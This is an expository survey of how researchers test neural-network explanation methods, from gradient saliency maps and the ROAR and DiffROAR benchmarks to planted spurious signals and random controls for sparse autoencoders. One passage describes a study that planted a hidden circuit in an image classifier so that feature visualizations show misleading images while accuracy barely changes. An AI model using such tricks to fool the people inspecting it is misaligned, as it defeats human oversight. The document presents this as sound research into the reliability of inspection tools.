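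A network with a simple penalty on large gradients did best of all, at 80%, although it was not trained to model the data. Smoothness may therefore matter as much as resemblance to the data. The researchers also used each network's maps to choose unimportant pixels to remove from the standard network's input. Maps from the penalised and score-matched networks identified these pixels better than the standard network's own maps, which suggests that a gradient map partly reflects the photographs rather than the particular classifier.

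One remedy is to differentiate a quantity that the added function cannot affect, such as the probability or the difference between two class scores. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) uses the difference between the scores of the predicted class and its closest competitor. In the example above, both the probability and the score difference have a gradient of zero with respect to x₂. But the gradient of a score difference explains only why the network chose one class over a particular rival, and a different rival may give a different map.

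The probability has the saturation problem instead. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that when a network is almost certain, noise left over from training can dominate the gradients of its probability and its training error. Two networks with almost the same error can also have very different gradients. For example, adding 0.001 · sin(100,000x) to the error changes it by at most 0.001 but changes its gradient by up to 100. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using gradients of raw scores, but for anyone who must use them, they recommend networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty.

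### Consequences for class images

The same argument applies to the class image. Maximising a score amounts to searching for the most probable image under the implicit model, so Srinivas and Fleuret doubt that such images reveal much about how a classifier tells classes apart. In the two-input example, with the penalty λ‖I‖², the class image for the first class is (1/λ, 0). Adding 100x₂ changes it to (1/λ, 50/λ), so an input that affects no prediction dominates the image.

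In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) examined feature visualizations, the modern descendants of the class image, which researchers make for any unit in a network. The search for such an image starts from random noise, and the result still does not look like a photograph. The group exploited this by building a small circuit into Inception-V1, a photograph classifier. A detector in the circuit distinguished photographs from generated images with 99.49% accuracy. The altered unit still responded to feathers in photographs, but for generated images the circuit switched to another unit, so the search could produce a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. Manipulating the whole last layer in this way reduced accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

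That attack requires access to the network, and Geirhos and colleagues think the scenario may rarely be plausible. More importantly, they found that even in unaltered networks, feature visualizations and natural images activate largely different paths. They also proved that feature visualization is guaranteed to be reliable only if the user already knows a great deal about the network. They still consider it useful for studying a network's inner units, but an image that strongly activates a unit may not show what activates it in photographs.

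### Removing the bright pixels

One way to test a saliency map is to delete the pixels it marks as important and see whether a classifier's accuracy falls. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) pointed out that accuracy may fall only because the classifier was not trained on images with missing pixels. They replaced a random 90% of the pixel values in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53% accuracy.

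Their protocol, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore includes retraining. It ranks the pixels of every training and test image by a saliency map, replaces the top share with the average colour and trains a new ResNet-50 from scratch, five times for each setting. The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the map has found the useful pixels. With 90% removed, the accuracies in per cent were:

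| Dataset | Intact images | Random removal | Signed gradient | Edge detector | SmoothGrad-Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.68 | 63.53 | 66.75 | 65.94 | 11.09 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 84.54 | 68.37 | 78.36 | 69.58 | 8.34 |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 66.65 | 38.12 | 56.08 | 44.33 | 12.40 |

Removing the pixels with the highest gradients reduced the model's accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Removing the pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients of 15 noisy copies of the image, reduced it far more.

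The gradient column does not exactly represent the 2013 map, because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed gradient, which puts strongly negative gradients last, while the 2013 map uses absolute values. They also tested squared gradients, which rank pixels in the same order as absolute values, and this ranking did slightly better than random. On this evidence, the 2013 map ranks pixels only slightly better than chance.

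*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, first posted in 2023 and revised for a 2026 workshop) showed that the protocol favours blurry maps. Blurring a map without using the network or the image cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A second filter, which spreads out each local peak, improved the score in 74 of 81. This is probably because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a new network can make up for scattered holes but not for one large hole. On the bird photographs of CUB-200, deleting 90% of the area as random pixels left an accuracy of 62%, while deleting it as a single random rectangle left 5.3%. Across saliency methods, the smoothness of the deleted area accounted for 82–95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share removed.

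This is a good reason to discount the large lead of SmoothGrad-Squared, which tends to remove whole objects. It is a weaker defence of the plain gradient, which did not clearly outperform random pixels, because those are scattered too. A better defence is that images contain redundant information. If a bird's beak and wing both identify the species, a map may correctly mark the beak that the original network relied on, and the new network can still learn to recognise the bird by its wing. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and removed different fractions of the pixels to look for the point where no redundant information remained.

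### Leakage between images

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, introduced DiffROAR, a measure that compares a map's brightest pixels with its dimmest. They ranked pixels by the size of the gradient, as the 2013 map does, then trained one network on images that kept only the top k% of pixels and another on images that kept only the bottom k%. The score is the first network's accuracy minus the second's. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means the dim pixels were more useful than the bright ones.

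The plain gradient did well on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, with positive scores at every level for a small fully connected network. On Fashion-MNIST, it did about as well as random ranking for the same kind of network. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10, which groups ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes, its score was negative whenever the images kept less than 40% of their pixels. Gradients of the training error gave similar results, so replacing class scores with probabilities doesn't fix the problem.

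Shah and colleagues also built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which part of each image mattered. Each image consists of two squares stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a pattern of lines that is the same in every image. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction, but the gradient maps of standard networks highlighted both squares.

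When the digit was always on top, the maps of standard networks marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues concluded that the pattern had been bright because a digit appeared in its place in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. This can happen with a linear score. Suppose a signal of +1 or −1 can occur in any of five positions, with zeros elsewhere, and the score is S = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅. For the input (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) the gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), so the map marks all five positions equally, though only the second contains the signal.

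A linear model has the same gradient for every image, but a deeper network's gradient could in principle highlight where the signal is in each one. Shah and colleagues proved that it need not, using an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer on a simplified BlockMNIST. One of the solutions that separate the classes by the widest margin has an equally large gradient at every position where a signal can occur and zero gradient elsewhere. A trained network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

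The gradient correctly measures sensitivity here, since adding a stroke at an empty position would change the score. But someone who asks why the network classified this image as a 1 wants to know where it detected the 1, and the map also marks places where it could detect one in other images.

### Better maps from robust networks

Shah and colleagues obtained much better maps from the same method by using adversarial training, which alters each training image, within a set limit, to raise the network's error as much as possible, and trains the network on the altered image. The resulting networks resist small malicious changes to images. Their gradient maps marked only the digit in BlockMNIST, and their DiffROAR scores were well above those of standard networks on the real datasets. Allowing larger alterations during training raised the scores further.

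Etmann and colleagues offered a partial explanation. For a linear classifier that decides by the sign of zᵀx, the distance from an image x to the nearest image with the opposite label is

ρ(x) = |zᵀx| / ‖z‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient z. For images of a given size, greater robustness therefore means a gradient that looks more like the image. They trained networks with gradient penalties of different strengths and found that, on ImageNet, the more robust ones had maps more similar to the photographs on average. Within a single network, though, there was no visible relation between the robustness of a photograph's label and the similarity of its map. They also warned against equating similarity with interpretability. Guided Backpropagation shows why, since its maps resemble the photograph because they partly copy it.

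*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) tested adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Adversarial training concentrated the plain gradient maps on fewer pixels and made them steadier when the images contained noise. But the maps changed more relative to changes in the scores, and accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette. Blurring the feature maps of an early layer during training recovered some of the lost stability.

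The group also showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale of 1 to 5, the students' average trust in the classification was 2.02 with maps from ordinary networks, 3.08 with adversarial training and 3.14 with the added blurring. Although adversarial training raised trust, it barely improved the maps' faithfulness. On ROAD, a variant of ROAR where higher is better in this study, the plain gradient's score rose from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 0.13 on ImageNette. Blurring raised the ImageNette score to 0.19, but Song and colleagues found that ROAD also favours blurry maps.

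Instability and leakage depend on the network, since the same calculation gives steadier and better-placed maps after different training. Non-uniqueness is a fault of the method, and adversarial training does not remove it. Because that training also works through the probabilities, one could add the same function to all of a robust network's scores and change its maps at will without affecting its accuracy or robustness. Training a robust network also doesn't help someone who has to explain a different network already in use, because the new network's maps describe only the new network, which may classify the same photograph for different reasons.

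## Later tests with planted faults and random controls

BlockMNIST made gradient maps easy to judge because Shah and colleagues knew which part of each image determined the label. Other researchers have planted faults in more realistic models to see whether an explanation reveals them. Others have followed the 2018 randomization test by checking whether a tool scores better than a random control.

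### Finding a fault nobody mentioned

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would reveal a network's reliance on a spurious signal that the user doesn't already know about. A spurious signal is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. For example, a network that grades arthritis from knee X-rays might rely on a hospital's tag in the images.

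They built faulty networks for three tasks: estimating a child's age group from a hand X-ray, grading knee arthritis and telling ten dog breeds apart. In each task they picked one class and altered its training images with a signal, which was a text tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network had learned the signal, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the chosen class. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every class and all three signals.

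They then compared maps using SSIM, the similarity index from the 2018 test. As a rule of thumb, they read 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The "known signal" score compares a faulty network's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal, so higher is better. The "unknown signal" score compares the maps of a faulty and a sound network for an image without the signal. If these look alike, the user gets no warning. The "false alarm" score compares a sound network's map of an image containing the signal with the same ideal map, and here a high score is bad. For the tag, the averages were:

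| Task | Method | Known signal | Unknown signal | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Hand X-rays | Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | Plain gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Knee X-rays | Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds | Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

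The plain gradient map marked the tag both in networks that relied on it and in networks that ignored it. For dog breeds, the maps from networks that ignored the tag were even closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the maps from networks that relied on it (0.71). A bright tag is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it. Guided Backpropagation scored best at detecting a known signal and worst on false alarms, as expected of a method that partly copies the image.

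With the blurred background, the plain gradient's known-signal score fell to between 0.13 and 0.29, and none of the four saliency methods scored above 0.35. Blur is hard for any saliency map to identify, because even a map that correctly highlighted the background would not show whether the network had used the blur, the colours or the scenery.

The unknown-signal scores are harder to interpret. On the researchers' scale, the plain gradient's score of 0.37 means that the maps from the faulty and sound networks were only weakly similar. But an engineer has no sound copy of the network to compare with, and noisy maps differ from one another anyway.

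In a more direct test, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. They saw the classifier's predictions alone, with SmoothGrad maps, or with one of two other kinds of explanation. Among people who had not been warned about possible spurious signals, the median rating for a faulty model was 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 without any explanation. The maps made people a little more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model, and the SmoothGrad median was still 3 among people who had been warned. Only people who had been warned and used TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user supplies, rejected the model, with a median rating of 2.

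Adebayo and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can confirm a suspicion about a visible signal if the user computes them for images that contain the signal. The false alarms cast doubt even on that use. Someone who suspects the tag can paste it onto other images and see whether the predictions change, which is how the researchers identified the faulty networks.

### Information that people cannot see

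Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human user with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the classifier to distinguish faulty from sound networks by their explanations, using 70 networks from each group, and tested it on the remaining 30 from each. The score is the classifier's accuracy in this test, and guessing gives 0.5.

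The saliency method was Integrated Gradients. On the dSprites dataset, accuracy was 0.80 for a planted square, 0.83 for a stripe and 0.72 for noise over the whole image. On 3dshapes, it was at least 0.987 for all three. It stayed above 0.98 even for images that did not contain the signal and came from classes unconnected with it, although people could see nothing suspicious in the maps for those images.

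This partly contradicts the earlier result, because the maps did contain information about the fault. But the classifier was trained on maps from 70 networks with the same fault, so the experiment did not test whether maps can reveal an unknown one. The classifier could also have used any other consistent difference between the two groups of networks. An engineer with a single suspect network has no such collection to learn from. The experiment also did not include the plain gradient.

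Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the SSIM measures. In a toy test, heat maps of pure noise had a known-signal score of 0.965, compared with 1 for ideal maps. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between two images of noise, so the result must depend on the index's setup. The constant C in the SSIM formula may be responsible, since it pushes the score towards 1 when the values in both maps are small.

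A smaller experiment in Birchfield's *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) did test the plain map. According to the textbook's preface, an AI model wrote it. A small network learned to tell cats from automobiles using 300 photographs of each, and every automobile in the training set had a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner. The network classified 98% of test images correctly with the square and 63% without it. A second network, trained without the square, scored 83.5% with it and 86.5% without it.

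The experiment recorded how often the brightest point of each map fell inside the square's location:

| Network | Test images | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square | With the square | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square | With the square | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the square | Without the square | 56% | 92% |

The location covers about 2.4% of the image, so 56% is far above chance. The map marked places where a signal could appear but did not, which was a fault in BlockMNIST but helps here, because a bright but empty corner points to the shortcut. Unlike the study by Adebayo and colleagues, this test produced no false alarms. But it used one small network and a conspicuous mark that always appeared in the same place. A hospital tag that moved around the image might leave a much fainter trace.

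### Comparison with radiologists

Medical images also allow saliency maps to be checked against a known answer, because radiologists can outline the disease. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) compared eight saliency methods, including the plain gradient, on chest X-rays. It measured the maps' overlap with radiologists' annotations by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. For collapsed lungs, the methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while a network trained to outline the disease scored 0.404. For pneumonia, they scored between 0.160 and 0.519, while a network trained to locate it scored 0.596. Every method failed at least one of the study's criteria, which also included sensitivity to weight randomization and repeatability.

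Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation*, compared seven saliency methods with human experts. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but all seven located disease significantly less well than the experts. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the experts on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes.

These studies are good evidence against using saliency maps to show a doctor where the disease is. They are weaker evidence about whether the maps show what the network relies on, because if the network relies on a tag, a faithful map will highlight the tag instead of the lung. The 2013 localisation contest has the same limitation.

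### An impossibility theorem

Planted faults show that a method fails in particular cases, while *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result about methods with two properties. The first is completeness, the adding-up property of Integrated Gradients. The second is linearity, which means that the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory, have both. For sufficiently flexible models, such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves, for instance whether it relies on a spurious feature.

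An example with one input shows how completeness can hide a model's behaviour. Take the two scores

S₁ = x and S₂ = x − sin(πx)

with reference 0 and input 2. Both scores rise from 0 to 2, so any complete method must give x an attribution of 2 in both models. But at x = 2 the slope of S₁ is 1 and that of S₂ is 1 − π, about −2.1. A small increase in x raises the first score and lowers the second, and the attribution can't tell them apart.

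The plain gradient does distinguish them. It is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it, but experiments have still found faults in it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting with a specific question about the model. Running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs can then answer that question better than a complicated attribution method.

### Random controls for sparse autoencoders

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* that interpretability research relied too much on intuition, and used saliency maps as one of their two main examples. They called for hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. A random control is one way to test such a hypothesis. If an explanation reflects what a model has learned, it should score better than one made without that learning.

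Researchers have since applied such controls to sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, a popular tool for studying language models. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token inside the network as a long list of numbers called an activation. An SAE is a separate network that approximates the activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

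x ≈ Σ_j z_j·d_j

An encoder computes the amounts z_j, most of which are zero, and a decoder stores the directions d_j. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers hope that it corresponds to one concept, such as legal terminology. Because an SAE can have tens of thousands of features, a language model usually writes a description of each from text that activates it. A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other text, and the accuracy of those predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

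Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the model being explained, as the 2018 test did. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. The interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smaller ones. A control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored near chance.

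The features themselves differed. In the trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, while those in the random models still mostly responded to one or a few tokens. A random network can preserve patterns already present in text, and an SAE may describe those patterns correctly. Heap and colleagues therefore claimed only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have found what a trained model has learned, not that SAEs miss it.

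Defenders of SAEs made a similar point in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One commenter explained that a feature for a single token is the easiest kind to score, because "activates on this token" is a simple rule. Others blamed the evaluation method and pointed out that Anthropic had already tested a random one-layer model in 2023. Its researchers found many single-token features but could not make sense of most of the other features.

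Another check is to train the SAE again from a different random start and see whether the same features recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high interpretability scores for a version of GPT-2, an older language model, with random weights, but the features did not recur. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that even on trained models, repeated runs share only about 30% of their features.

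Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE instead. One version had a decoder with fixed random directions, and another had a fixed random encoder. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the decoder's directions move, but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The rest of each SAE trained normally.

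They reported that these controls nearly matched fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. Probing measures how well a single feature predicts a concept such as sentiment. Editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country a city is in, without disturbing others. The scores come from different controls, and no single control matched the trained version on everything. For one common type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, the results were:

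| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Random guessing scores 0.5 on probing, so the gaps there are larger than they look. Across all models and layers tested, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

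The soft-frozen version is also only partly random, because its decoder can still learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduced the editing score only to 0.681, but a direction within that limit can still have a similarity of 0.31 to a learned one.

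Korznikov and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer, which is harder to dismiss. They built artificial activations from 3,200 directions, some far more common than others, and trained four types of SAE to recover them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs.

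### Tools that describe activations in words

Newer tools translate a model's activations into text. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words, a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and the two train together to make the reconstruction accurate. A description might only repeat what anyone could infer from the model's input text, so the natural control is to withhold the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) did this for earlier activation-to-text tools and found that, on some tasks, the descriptions added nothing to what the input text already revealed.

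Natural language autoencoders have had mixed results against similar controls. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or a writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. But they cite a study in which natural language autoencoders and several other tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. On some of their own tests, longer training improved the reconstruction of the activations while the descriptions became less useful.

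Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the second model in one released autoencoder, which reconstructs activations, could distinguish true descriptions from false ones. It ranked the true description above one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the false description differed by a single false claim, it ranked the true one higher only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points, sample of 35). Guessing would give 50%, so the difference could be due to chance.
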